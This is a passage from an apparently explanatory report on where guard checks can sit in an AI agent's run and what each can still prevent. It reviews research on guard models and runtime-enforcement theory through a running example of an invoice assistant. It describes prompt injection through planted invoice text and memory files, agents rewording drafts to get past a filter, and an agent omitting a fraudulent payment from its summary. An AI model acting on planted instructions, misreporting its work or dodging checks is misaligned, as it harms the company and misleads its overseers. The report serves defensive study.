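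Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, made 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Auto mode contributed little to this result, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average without it.

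Wu and colleagues got less favourable results when they ran auto mode on their tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. The figure was 6.9% when they replaced auto mode with Caper. They used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so this tests the design more than Anthropic's product. But the classifier couldn't have detected what the tool would do, whichever model it used.

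Ji and colleagues tested auto mode with requests that left the target or scope unclear. It missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority and flagged 20% of the acceptable ones, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of their work. Among the actions that auto mode's classifier evaluated, the miss rate was 70%. The overall rate is higher partly because auto mode allows some actions, including edits to files inside the project, without running the classifier.

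### Which actions reach the check

Auto mode deliberately leaves project edits unchecked, and developers can usually reverse them. Other actions bypass a check because of where the check sits in the software. AEGIS, for instance, can't stop a call made outside the library it monitors. To measure how often this happens, Toyoda and colleagues replayed the same 15 actions under different controls, without a language model, so that every run was identical. A sensor in the core of the operating system recorded what happened. They compared its record with the control's log and classed each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something else, such as a network filter.

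Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or read stored credentials directly.

| Where the control sits | Checked | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached over the web | Only calls to those tools | All other actions |
| Inside the agent's software | All 7 tool calls | All 8 other actions |
| Inside the agent's software, plus a gateway | All 7 tool calls | All 8 other actions |
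| Core of the operating system | 7 of the 8 other actions | All 7 tool calls and one network message |

Adding a gateway to a control inside the agent's software gave more detail about the tool calls but covered no extra actions. Pairing the control inside the agent's software with one in the core of the operating system would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't run that combination. In the gateway setup, blocking outgoing network connections prevented two more actions without checking them.

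"Checked" here means only that the action went through the control. A company needs to know both whether each action reaches the control and how often the control is right. The miss rates of guard models such as StepGuard measure only the control's accuracy, because the guard receives every action in the tests.

### Problems in runs that succeed

An agent can get the right result by a bad method. Suppose the invoice assistant finds two account numbers for a supplier, picks one without asking and happens to be right. This run would pass a test of the final result.

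*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in 31,264 runs by OpenClaw agents built on six different models. The tasks came from a standard test of tool use, and an automatic check determined whether the agent had completed each one. Of the 31,135 runs that passed, 2,904 (9.33%) were still labelled as having an anomaly in the process. The anomalies include ignoring an error and carrying on, acting on weak evidence, and writing to a file or outside system before resolving an ambiguity. These are signs of unreliable work, though most may have caused no harm.

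A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced the labels in four stages. It picked out runs that needed closer examination, assigned each a type of anomaly or sent it for review, located the step where the problem began, and checked that its answers were consistent. It used the result of the task as context, but the result didn't determine the label.

Two people independently judged 300 runs to test the model's labels, and the researchers settled their disagreements. The labels matched the final human verdict in 280 runs (93.3%), but 275 of the 300 runs were normal, so a model that called every run normal would have matched in 91.7%. The two people agreed with each other in 92.7%. In a separate set of 140 runs chosen to include more anomalies, the model matched the final human verdict in 128, while the people initially agreed with each other in 118.

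These comparisons also tested labels from a later round, in which the same model judged each run in a single call. The 9.33% figure comes from the earlier four-stage labels, so it is best read as a rough estimate.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether other models could find the anomalies. GPT-5.4, with no special training, found 81% of the labelled runs, but it flagged 42% of all runs, though only 15% were labelled. Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model that they had trained on the labels, also found 81% but flagged only 18% of all runs. Both models judged completed runs, and a check in the middle of a run would have less information.

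## Checks on the draft answer and on the final answer

When the invoice assistant has finished with the folder, it writes a summary for the employee. A draft check and a final check could run the same detector on this summary, but only the draft check leaves the assistant another turn to revise it. The software can return the draft with a note on what is wrong, and the assistant can fix it, reopening an invoice if necessary. After a final check, the software can only release the summary, withhold it, cut part of it or replace it.

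Suppose the summary includes an employee's home address, copied by mistake from an expense claim. A final check can fix this by deleting the address. But if the summary lists six payments and the assistant made only five, someone has to go back to the record to find out which payment to remove. If the error is caught in a draft check, the draft can be sent back to the assistant to do this.

The final check in *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, can't send an answer back to the model. It screens the answer for harmful content and samples several answers to the same request, because disagreement among them suggests that the model's answer is uncertain. If the system looked up documents, the check also tests whether the answer agrees with them. It then releases the answer or replaces it with a safe alternative. This decision is independent of the earlier checks,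 so a mistaken approval at the start doesn't carry over to the end.

In *SciTrace* (2026), a system for agents that do scientific research, the last check receives the finished paper and every risk signal from the earlier stages. It can raise the risk level when two types of risk occur together. This should help with dangers that build up gradually, though a false alarm early in the run could also count against a harmless paper.

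### Checking a revised answer again

A check's result applies only to the text that was checked. If the assistant revises a summary to remove a home address, it might also drop the sentence that reports a failed payment. The software should therefore check the revised summary again before releasing it.

Some workflows don't review an agent's work again after the agent fixes it. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a reviewer compares each piece of a coding agent's work with a fixed list of defects. The agent fixes the serious defects and passes the rest to the user, without asking for a second review. This saves time, and a user who reads the result may notice a bad fix. Skipping the second review would be riskier for an answer that goes straight to a customer.

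The system in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) combines the work of several agents into one decision and allows exactly one repair if a check flags that decision. The model that wrote the decision receives its previous answer, a list of the requirements that answer violated and the original formatting instruction. If the check also flags the new version, the software doesn't carry out the decision.

A limit on repairs keeps the agent and the check from going back and forth indefinitely. It also limits how many chances an unsafe answer has to get through. Suppose the check misses a share *m* of unsafe drafts, and the agent keeps producing unsafe drafts until one passes. If the check's errors are independent, the chance that it releases an unsafe draft within *n* attempts is

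1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If every draft is bad and the check independently misses each one 10% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is 10% for one draft, 27% for three and 65% for ten. Real agents should do better, because the feedback will usually lead them to fix the problem. But feedback can also help an agent get past the check without fixing anything. If the check flags the words "new bank account", the next draft might refer to "updated payment details". When the agent reaches the limit on drafts, the software should withhold the last one or pass it to a person, since releasing it would defeat the purpose of the check.

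The software also has to release the same text that passed the check. *EAIR* (2026), a study of companies that use several agents together, describes one way to ensure this. The agents investigate a technical incident, and one of them writes the official report. The researchers wanted to prevent the report from blaming an outside vendor merely because someone with apparent authority had said so, so they added a check that the reporting agent must pass before it can fill in the official cause and summary.

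The check doesn't receive the claim of authority. It examines the order of events, how the supposed cause could have produced the incident, whether reversing it helped, and whether the evidence rules out other causes. Each approval covers one entry for one incident, with its cited sources, and the writer can use it only once. In 20 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the report never blamed the vendor on authority alone, and the agents completed the report every time. These results are encouraging, but all 20 runs used the same implementation and tested the failure the check was built for. Zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%.

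### DeepResearchGuard

DeepResearchGuard, Huang and colleagues' system for research agents, checks the request, the research plan, the web sources and the drafted report. The severity of a problem determines the remedy, except for problems in the sources.

| Severity | In a request or report | In a plan | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Crime, sexual content, hate, misinformation | Breaks safety policy, ignores instructions, invents facts | Refuse the request, block the report, or stop or redo the plan |
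| 2 | Private data, profanity, excessive demands on computing | Faulty reasoning, later steps that become vague | Redact or rewrite, then continue |
| 1 | Broken formatting, gibberish | Too few steps, imprecise steps | Repair, then continue |
| 0 | No problem | No problem | Continue unchanged |

Severity depends mostly on the type of problem, much less on how bad the particular case is. The guard could block an entire report over one false claim, even if deleting a sentence would fix it. Yet it only redacts a report that reveals someone's home address. The rule has some flexibility, since the paper also mentions redacting "borderline misinformation".

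A rewrite can change a lot. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a 50,000-word strategy for a fantasy sorceress, with at least 2,000 examples, 500 citations and versions in 200 languages. The guard rates the request at severity 2 and cuts it to 3,000 words with 10 to 15 examples. The user gets a usable report, but it is much smaller than the one they asked for.

The guard on web sources applies simple rules to each address, such as flagging link shorteners and addresses longer than 54 characters, and uses a language model to judge the content. It then scores each source from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, authority and timeliness. A malicious source gets the lowest score and a warning label, but it still goes to the model that writes the report. If that model uses the source despite the warning, the guard on the report is the only remaining protection.

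Each guard looks up similar past cases before giving a verdict. If its confidence in the verdict is below 0.5, it asks a person to confirm. It raises this threshold to 0.7 or 0.8 after warning signs, such as severity rising from one stage to the next. About 21% of cases needed human confirmation.

When a report needs editing, a language model receives it along with the problem's category, severity and a short description. Afterwards, the guard scores the report for coherence, credibility, safety, depth and breadth. These scores are used only in a summary for the user. As Huang and colleagues describe the procedure, the edited report doesn't go back for another verdict even if its safety score is low.

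#### Results by stage

Huang and colleagues tested the system on 828 requests, 200 safe and 628 with some kind of problem. They measured the share of problem cases that the system stopped or revised, which they call the defence success rate, and the share of safe cases it refused. On average across five models, the guards raised defence success from 40.3% to 56.8% and cut refusals of safe requests from 12.4% to 6.4%.

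The comparison favours the guarded system because an unguarded model gets credit only when it refuses. Of the 628 problem requests, 309 have problems rated severity 1 or 2, such as profanity, typos or broken formatting. Refusing a request because of typos would usually be a mistake, so part of the improvement probably comes from cleaning up requests that were never dangerous.

To measure what each guard contributes, the researchers added them one at a time to a system built on o4-mini, an OpenAI model.

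| Guards in place | Defence success | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 13.7% |
| Request | 45.1% | 6.4% |
| Request and plan | 48.4% | 6.5% |
| Request, plan and sources | 50.1% | 6.8% |
| All four | 53.7% | 6.5% |

The guard on the request accounts for 12.7 of the 21.3 points gained, partly because most of the benchmark consists of problem requests. It was also added first, so its share includes the cases it caught that a later guard could also have caught. The guard on the report still added 3.6 points, slightly more than the guard on the plan.

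Separate tests show how often the guards were wrong at each stage. The ranges cover the five models.

| Stage | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 33–45% | 8–10% |
| Plan | 10–15% | 16–58% |
| Report | 41–61% | 0–6% |

On sources, the guard found at least one malicious source in only 12–35% of the cases that contained any.

With four of the five models, the guard missed a larger share of bad reports than of bad requests, although more evidence was available by then. The reports should have been fairly easy to judge, because a language model had rewritten ordinary reports so that every section fitted one of the bad categories. A real report might have only one dangerous paragraph. The test set has only 50 such reports, and some of the categories, such as poor formatting, are harmless. The requests and reports also come from different test sets, so the miss rates aren't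 directly comparable. Still, a guard that misses over 40% of bad reports is weak as a final check.

Using a better guard model, GPT-5, raised defence success from 53.7% to 62.5%, and the system refused slightly fewer safe requests. The guards also increased average run times from 2–5 minutes to 8–11 minutes, which includes web access, rewriting and waiting for people.

### AgentDoG's check before the reply

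AgentDoG checks the agent's run once, just before the reply reaches the user. A program between the agent and the user records the request, every tool call and every result. When the agent has written its reply, the program holds it and gives AgentDoG the whole record. The program sends the reply to the user if AgentDoG judges it safe, and otherwise blocks or replaces it. The agent gets no chance to revise, so AgentDoG is a final check in this setup.

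*AgentDoG 1.5* gives three reasons for this position:

- **Delay.** Checking every tool call would slow the agent down.
- **Availability.** Developers can add their own checks only where the agent's software has a hook, a point at which it can run outside code. The hooks vary between agents, but the paper's survey found one before the reply in the widely used ones.
- **A view of the whole run.** A check on a single step can miss a danger that builds up over several, as with the emailed payroll file.

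The delay argument depends on the guard. AgentDoG writes out an analysis before each verdict, and the paper's timings imply that the version with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 to 11 seconds per verdict. Checking 100 tool calls would add around 15 minutes, compared with about one minute for StepGuard, which is about the same size.

#### The test

The researchers tested AgentDoG with an OpenClaw agent on cases from three benchmarks. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 cases in which an attacker plants text in a file, email or web page that the agent reads while working. The researchers used 16 of these, all about finance. They also used 260 cases from AgentHazard in which the reply might leak the agent's hidden instructions or tool descriptions.

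The other 35 cases come from CIK-Bench, a set of attacks on the files that an agent keeps between sessions, including its memories and skills. Wang, Tu and colleagues created the benchmark and ran it on a live agent with access to Gmail and the payment service Stripe (*Your Agent, Their Asset*, 2026).

The table shows how many unsafe replies reached the user. It includes Llama Guard 3, the chat filter that did poorly on recorded agent runs in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

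| Test cases | No guard | Llama Guard 3 | AgentDoG, 0.8 billion parameters | AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety (16) | 9 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| AgentHazard (260) | 109 | 109 | 76 | 70 |
| CIK-Bench (35) | 33 | 14 | 30 | 15 |

AgentDoG's clearest advantage is on AgentHazard, where Llama Guard 3 stopped nothing. A leaked tool description looks like ordinary technical text, so a filter trained to find harmful language has little to detect. Even there, the larger AgentDoG let through 70 of the 109 unsafe replies. On the other two benchmarks, it was about as good as Llama Guard 3, which runs in about a tenth of a second.

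The ClawSafety result is based on only 16 cases, so the true rate of unsafe replies with the larger guard could plausibly be from 4% to 46%. The comparison also includes no false alarm rate, so a guard that blocked every reply would get a perfect score. Before using AgentDoG, a company would need to know how many good replies it blocks.

#### What the test leaves out

The test includes only cases where the harm lies in the reply, so blocking the reply can still prevent it. This is a fair way to test how well the guard recognises unsafe replies. But it gives little evidence of how much of an agent's total harm a check at this point can prevent, because it excludes harm from earlier actions.

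The difference is clearest for CIK-Bench. In the original study, Wang and colleagues tested each model on 88 cases and looked for outside evidence of harm. They checked whether an email had arrived at the attacker's address, whether Stripe had confirmed a refund and whether files had disappeared. A guard that reads the reply can't stop any of these, because they happen while the agent is still working. The AgentDoG test therefore kept only the 35 cases that could be judged from the reply, for example because it contained private information.

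Scores for the finance cases are harder to interpret. A reply counts as unsafe if it indicates that the agent has completed a harmful financial action. If the guard blocks a reply that reports a transfer to an attacker, the case counts as safe, even if the agent has already made the transfer.

*AgentDoG 1.5* acknowledges that its guard "cannot fully prevent harms that have already occurred through earlier external side effects". It recommends also checking selected tool calls, limiting permissions and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. This advice is sensible, and it weakens the case for relying only on the check before the reply.

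### Answers that appear word by word

Many assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the software has no complete draft to check before the user starts reading. *NExT-Guard* (2026) points out that a check on the full answer may detect harmful text only after it has appeared on the screen.

*PGuard* (2026) uses the model's own internal state to check each token (a word or part of a word) as the model produces it. Developers choose whether a detection triggers a report, interrupts the answer or redirects it, and they can send flagged text to a slower model for a closer check.

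A check that runs on tokens as they are generated has to judge a sentence before it is complete. "You can poison a dog with a bar of chocolate" sounds like an instruction until it continues "so keep it out of reach". According to *FreoStream* (2026), this lack of later context makes these checks block harmless text on sensitive subjects and miss some attacks.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences instead. The model writes its first sentence into a buffer, a temporary store that the user can't see. While the model writes the second sentence, the guard reads the request and the first sentence. If the guard finds no problem, the software displays the first sentence and the guard then checks the first two together. If the guard finds a problem, the software can stop the answer before displaying the latest sentence checked.

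The guard adds little delay because it checks the answer while the model is still writing. The average answer in the tests had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model had to pause for every check, the delay would be 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. But a model that writes 160 tokens per second takes about 62 milliseconds to write a piece, so each check finishes before the next piece is ready. Only the last check adds a delay, of 36 milliseconds. A model twice as fast finishes each piece before the guard has checked the previous one, and the delay grows to about 100 milliseconds.

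The table gives averages over five benchmarks, one of which Yu, Wang and colleagues built themselves.

| Guard | Designed to check | Unsafe answers caught within two sentences | Safe answers flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | Sentences | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Tokens | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| WildGuard | Full answers | 80.1% | 22.3% |

WildGuard's high false alarm rate suggests that a guard designed for full answers often misjudges partial ones. Including many partial answers in SentGuard's training raised the share of unsafe answers it caught within two sentences from 61% to 89% on one benchmark.

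SentGuard caught about 80% of unsafe answers at the first sentence, before the user saw anything. It caught another 10% at the second sentence, when the first was already on the screen, and the rest later or not at all. The sentences that got through may have been harmless, but the software can't take them back. The check before a sentence is displayed is therefore a final check, and the agent can revise only what is still in the buffer.

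For an agent, holding back the whole answer until it has been checked is usually simpler. At 80 tokens per second, a 160-token summary takes two seconds to write, which hardly matters after a run of several minutes. The software can display progress messages in the meantime. Holding the answer also allows a check to compare its parts. If the agent writes at the start of the summary that all payments went to known accounts and later lists a payment to an unknown one, a check on the full text can catch the contradiction before the employee reads either statement.

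### Emails

The invoice assistant uses a tool to email its summary, so the summary is both an answer and an action. The assistant's final message to the employee may say only "I've emailed the summary", and a check on that message would come after the email had gone out.

The software therefore has to check the email before the sending tool runs, so this is a trajectory check on a proposed action. If the software returns a rejected email to the assistant for rewriting, the check also serves as a draft check.

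Two of the three benchmarks in the AgentDoG test show how much this timing matters. In ClawSafety, an attack can count as successful once the attacker's details appear in an email draft, although a check could still remove them before the email is sent. In some CIK-Bench cases, the attack succeeds when an email reaches the attacker's address, which is too late for a check to rewrite it.

A check on an email should also cover every recipient and attachment, not just the text. A summary that is harmless when sent to the employee can be a serious leak if a hidden copy goes to someone outside the company. Approval should apply only to the exact version the person approved. *EAIR* does something similar with its single-use approvals. If the assistant adds a recipient after the email is approved, the software should ask for approval again.

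### When withholding the answer hides the damage

Suppose every earlier check misses the planted line, and the assistant pays 4,000 euros to the attacker. Its draft summary includes the payment and the last four digits of the account number. A check that reads the whole run compares the account with the company's supplier notes and correctly flags the summary as the result of an attack.

If the software now withholds the summary and displays a standard refusal, the employee doesn't find out about the payment. They might assume the assistant did nothing and run the task again, which could send the attacker a second payment. They also lose time in which the bank might still have stopped the transfer. The company would have been better off without the check, because the original summary would at least have given the employee a chance to notice the strange account number. Yet if the test of AgentDoG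 had included this case and scored it like the other finance cases, the blocked summary would have counted as a success.

With a draft check, the software can ask the assistant to rewrite the summary and state clearly that the payment looks fraudulent. But the assistant has read the attacker's text and may still be following it, so the software shouldn't rely on the assistant alone to warn the user. The software can write its own warning from the payment tool's log, giving the amount, the account, the time and the reason for suspicion. It can also do this after a final check, because the warning needs no further turn from the assistant.

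The planted line could also include an instruction to leave the payment out of the summary. The summary would then look normal, and a check that reads only the text would pass it. OpenClawBench similarly found runs that passed a test of the result despite faults along the way. A simple program can compare the summary with the log and add any missing payments.

Sometimes the answer also contains text that the user shouldn't receive. If the summary quotes a colleague's salary, the software can remove that line and still show the employee every payment.

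## How the moment of detection limits the remedy

Once the assistant has paid the attacker, the best remedy left may be to warn the employee. A few seconds earlier, the software could have blocked the payment, and before that it could have deleted the planted line. Checks later in a run generally have more evidence to use but fewer remedies available. Both trends have exceptions, which affect where a check should go.

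### What grows and what shrinks

*Eₜ* is the record of everything before step *t*. If the software keeps a full log, *Eₜ₊₁* contains all of *Eₜ*, so the evidence never shrinks. A check can still miss some of it, for example when Codex shortens a long history or a guard reads only the last 20 steps. More evidence also doesn't guarantee better judgement, as DeepResearchGuard's high miss rate on reports showed.

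Remedies are harder to count, because some appear only during the run. The software can't delete a planted line before it has the text of the invoice, or cancel a payment that the assistant hasn't ordered. What shrinks is the set of outcomes that are still possible. Call this set *Fₜ*, where an outcome is the complete history of a run and its effects. Each action rules out some histories and adds none, so

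*Fₜ₊₁* ⊆ *Fₜ*

Refunds fit this rule too. If the bank can return the money, "paid and refunded" was a possible outcome from the start, so the payment ruled out fewer outcomes than it seemed to.

The set of outcomes still possible shrinks in jumps as an agent acts. Listing a folder or opening an invoice leaves it almost unchanged, while releasing a payment removes every outcome in which the money never left. An agent that only reads and then answers rules out very little until it sends the answer, so a check just before the reply can still prevent most of the harm it might do.

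| Remedy | Kinds of check that can use it | Too late once |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the whole request | Ingress | The agent has acted |
| Narrow the agent's permissions | Ingress, trajectory | The agent has used the permission |
| Remove planted text | Ingress, trajectory | The agent has read it |
| Ask the user | Ingress, trajectory, draft | The doubtful step has taken effect |
| Block or replace an action | Trajectory | The action has run |
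| Return the answer for revision | Draft | The agent has no further turn |
| Cut, replace or withhold the answer | Draft, final | The user has received it |
| Undo an earlier action | Trajectory, draft, final | The effect has become permanent |
| Warn the user | All | Never, but the warning loses value with time |

The remedies available early in a run are mostly broad. Refusing a request to pay a folder of invoices leaves all of them unpaid, whereas blocking one payment later in the run lets the agent finish the rest of the job.

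### When a later check allows a better remedy

An early check sometimes cannot distinguish an unsafe run from a safe one. In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to decide when to intervene, partly on 512 pairs of runs. The runs in each pair are identical until the step where one of them breaks the rules. At that step, a single difference, such as a permission or the recipient of a message, makes one run unsafe while the other stays safe. A check that runs before that step receives the same input for both runs, so it has to flag both or neither. Its miss rate and false alarm rate on these pairs therefore always add up to 100%.

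Waiting for a later check can cost less than refusing a run at the start, even though real runs usually contain some early hints. Suppose one run in 20 contains a fraudulent invoice for 4,000 euros, an ingress check can't tell which, and every refused or blocked run costs 50 euros in staff time. Letting every run through would cost an average of 200 euros per run, while refusing every run would cost 50 euros. A payment check that misses 10% of the frauds and flags 1% of the safe runs would lower the average to about 23 euros. With these figures, refusing at the start would cost less only if the payment check missed more than about 24% of the frauds.

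The main reason to stop a run early is that the check just before the harm can fail. An agent that has read a planted instruction may try several routes to the same goal, and a check has to catch each one. Stopping earlier also avoids wasted work. Asking the user early is often a good compromise, because the run can still either continue or stop.

### Three landmarks in an unsafe run

Gu and colleagues mark three steps in every unsafe run:

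- The signal *s* is the first step at which the risk is visible in the record.
- The boundary *b* is the step that breaks the policy.
- The last preventable step *h* is the latest step at which intervening still prevents the harm.

The three steps always come in the order *s* ≤ *b* ≤ *h*, and two or all three can be the same step. The check judges each action before the agent executes it, so *h* is the step at which the agent proposes the harmful action.

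In the invoice case, suppose the bank's tool needs three calls to pay someone new. The assistant lists the folder (step 1), opens the altered invoice (step 2), adds the attacker's account as a payee (step 3), prepares the payment (step 4) and releases it (step 5). A reasonable labelling is *s* = 3, *b* = 4 and *h* = 5. The planted line arrives after step 2 but doesn't count as the signal, because the labelling instructions require an action by the agent that reveals the coming harm. If the assistant ignores the line, the run is safe and has no landmarks.

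The guard has three options at each step. It can let the action run, pause the task to ask a question, or stop the action. During training, its score depended on the stage:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before *s*, or anywhere in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From *s* until just before *b* | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At *b*, if *h* comes later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between *b* and *h* | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
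| At *h* | −1 | −1 | +1 |

For the invoice run, the guard would score best by staying silent for two steps, asking about the new payee at step 3, and stopping the run if the assistant still prepared the payment. The score for a question falls from +1 to −1 as the harm gets closer. The −1 at *h* is a design choice, since a question that holds the payment until the employee answers could also prevent the theft. The penalty might make sense if users tend to approve whatever the software shows them.

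A single score for the whole run would penalise a correct "continue" at step 1 because of a miss at step 5. Gu and colleagues therefore compare each response only with other responses to the same record at the same step. If response *i* scores *rᵢ*, and *n* responses reached that step, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = *rᵢ* − (sum of the other scores) / (*n* − 1)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If four of eight responses at step 3 continue, two ask a question and two stop, the advantage is about +1.29 for asking, +0.71 for stopping and −1 for continuing. The guard therefore learns to prefer asking at that step without learning to avoid stopping.

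Safe steps greatly outnumber unsafe ones, which posed a separate problem. In 80% of the examples in the first round of training, the right decision was to continue. In the second round, Gu and colleagues gave the two classes equal total weight. They also had the guard write rules from its own false alarms, explaining when an apparent violation is harmless. They kept a rule only if it marked as harmless at least half of a sample of the false alarms it was based on and none of the similar real violations.

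### How well guards time their interventions

Gu and colleagues examined 1,260 unsafe runs in which the agent took at least one action before the harmful one. The larger StepSafe, with 8 billion parameters, first intervened exactly at *h* in 29.3% of them, intervened earlier in about 60%, and missed 10.9%. Among the other open guards, SafePred first intervened exactly at *h* most often, in 22.1% of runs.

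The smaller version, with 4 billion parameters, first intervened at *h* in 29.7% of unsafe runs, one step before *h* in 29.4%, and two or more steps before in 19.5%. It missed 21.3%. Some of the interventions two or more steps early may have been correct, because the risk may already have been visible, but others were probably reactions to something harmless in a run that happened to go wrong later. Training on both kinds of feedback, descriptions of real violations and the false-alarm rules, cut these early interventions from 22.8% to 19.5% and raised misses by about one percentage point.

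The wider comparison covers 4,033 runs from five benchmarks. The paper's "attack success rate" is the share of unsafe runs in which the guard didn't intervene by *h*. The last column, *J*, is the percentage of unsafe runs flagged at any point plus the percentage of safe runs never flagged, minus 100. A guard that flags runs at random scores about zero.

| Guard | Safe runs never flagged | Unsafe runs missed or caught too late | *J* |
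|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.5% | 18.0% | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.5% | 22.2% | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 21.0% | 55.7 |
| StepSafe-8B | 74.8% | 21.7% | 54.4 |
| StepSafe-4B | 80.0% | 27.6% | 53.0 |
| StepGuard | 78.5% | 32.7% | 46.2 |
| AgentDoG | 41.3% | 8.2% | 34.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 34.7% | 4.7% | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.9% | 47.0% | 28.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 48.7% | 75.6% | −7.6 |

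AgentDoG and ShieldAgent let the fewest unsafe runs through, but they also flagged most of the safe ones. AgentDoG is designed to judge a whole run just before the reply, whereas this test counted a run as flagged if the guard flagged any step, which gives a guard many chances to raise a false alarm. The result is therefore a poor guide to how AgentDoG would do when used as intended. StepSafe is the most balanced of the open guards, but the best general-purpose models did better without special training.

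Qwen3Guard-Gen is the clearest example of detection coming too late to be useful. It flagged 43.7% of the unsafe runs at some point but only 24.4% by *h*, so more than two in five of its detections came after the harm.

#### Who placed the landmarks

A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each complete run and then placed the landmarks. A second model accepted, revised or rejected each label. This procedure has several weaknesses.

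- **Hindsight.** A model that knows how a run ends can find a warning sign at step 3 that a live check would have had no reason to notice.
- **Shared habits.** StepSafe learned from one set of GPT-5.6 labels, and another set determined its timing scores. Part of its success at hitting *h* may come from having learned where GPT-5.6 tends to put *h*. StepSafe-8B also ended up almost level with Luna itself in the comparison.
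- **Unclear boundaries.** In the invoice run, a labeller could argue that adding the attacker as a payee already enables the theft, which would move *b* from step 4 to step 3.

Gu and colleagues compared the landmarks with the benchmarks' original labels, which record only whether a run is unsafe. If the labeller had placed *h* too early, many correct detections would have counted as late. For 12 of the 14 guards, the share of unsafe runs caught no later than *h* was within 2.3 percentage points of the share caught at any time. This is good evidence that *h* isn't systematically too early, but it could still be too late, because a late *h* would also make the two shares agree.

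The guards also judged recorded runs, so nobody answered their questions and no agent continued after a guard stopped it. The scores measure when a guard intervenes, not whether the intervention leads to a good result.

### What each kind of check can enforce

Even a check that never makes a mistake can't enforce every rule. Computer scientists worked out the limits long before AI agents, in the theory of runtime enforcement. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that follow a program step by step and can do only one thing, which is to halt it before a forbidden step. He treated a policy as the set of runs it allows, and proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*. A policy *P* is a safety property if every run *x* that breaks it has a finite opening part *p* that no continuation can repair:

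if *x* ∉ *P*, then some finite opening part *p* of *x* satisfies *py* ∉ *P* for every continuation *y*

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The violation happens at a definite step, and nothing the program does later can undo it. The payroll rule has the same form, since it forbids the assistant to email outsiders after opening the payroll file. A monitor can enforce it by recording one fact, whether the assistant has opened that file.

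Some rules that companies care about aren't safety properties. For example, "every approved invoice eventually gets paid" isn't a safety property, because the assistant could still pay at any point in an unfinished run. Halting it makes things worse by preventing payment. Rules about what an agent's behaviour reveals are even harder to check. A company might require that the order in which the assistant pays suppliers reveal nothing about staff salaries. A single run can't show whether this rule holds, because that depends on what the assistant would have done if the salaries had been different.

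*Edit Automata* (Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker, 2005) gave the monitor more powers. An edit automaton can halt the program, but it can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action of its own. The paper requires the resulting run to obey the policy, and a run that already obeys it to keep its meaning.

In one of their examples, customers can take apples and pay for them in either order, as long as they pay for what they take. A customer who has taken apples but not yet paid is violating the policy, but can fix this by paying. A monitor that can only halt must either forbid taking first, which blocks legitimate transactions, or allow it and risk a theft. An edit automaton can hold back the "take" until the payment arrives and then release both. This delay lets it enforce a policy that isn't a safety property.

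The same method works for an agent. If each payment needs an entry in the company's accounts, the software can hold the payment until the agent has written the entry. Caper's sandbox works similarly.

The theory also clarifies the differences between the four kinds of check:

- An ingress check that can only refuse is a monitor that must halt at step zero or not at all. To guarantee anything about later actions, it has to refuse every request that could go wrong. It becomes much more powerful when it sets limits that other software enforces during the run, such as a list of permitted accounts.
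- A trajectory check that ends the run when it blocks an action is Schneider's monitor. If it skips the action and lets the agent continue, it can suppress, and if it can also add steps, such as a missing entry in the accounts, it has the full powers of an edit automaton.
- A draft check holds back one action, the answer, while the agent edits it.
- A final check can suppress or change the answer but has no power over earlier actions. It can enforce "the summary contains no home addresses" but not "the assistant pays only known accounts".

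These are upper limits because the theory assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor and that the monitor recognises every violation. In practice, monitors miss many violations and some actions bypass monitoring. Holding back an action also works only if the agent can continue without the result. The software can delay a payment for an hour, but an assistant that has asked for the text of an invoice can't do much until it arrives.

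Schneider's monitor has to halt the agent by *b*, because executing that step breaks the policy. A check meant to prevent the harm can act later, up until *h*. If the company's policy forbids even preparing a payment to an unknown account, a check that acts at step 5 is too late to enforce the policy but still saves the money.

### The invoice run, stage by stage

The table follows the attack through the whole run, on the assumption that no earlier check caught it.

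| Stage | What is known | What can be done | What is already lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingress: the request | An ordinary request, the supplier notes and the list of tools | Refuse, or limit payments to accounts on file | Nothing |
| Trajectory: the invoice text, before the assistant reads it | The planted line and an account number that differs from the notes | Remove the line, or ask the employee about the account | Nothing |
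| Trajectory: the assistant adds the payee (*s*) | The assistant is acting on the planted line | Ask, or block the new payee | The chance to keep the line away from the assistant |
| Trajectory: the assistant releases the payment (*h*) | The exact payee and amount | Block the payment and remove the payee | Work on a payment that can't go ahead |
| Draft: the summary | The completed payment and how the assistant describes it | Have the summary corrected, warn the employee, ask the bank to recall the money | 4,000 euros, unless the bank gets it back |
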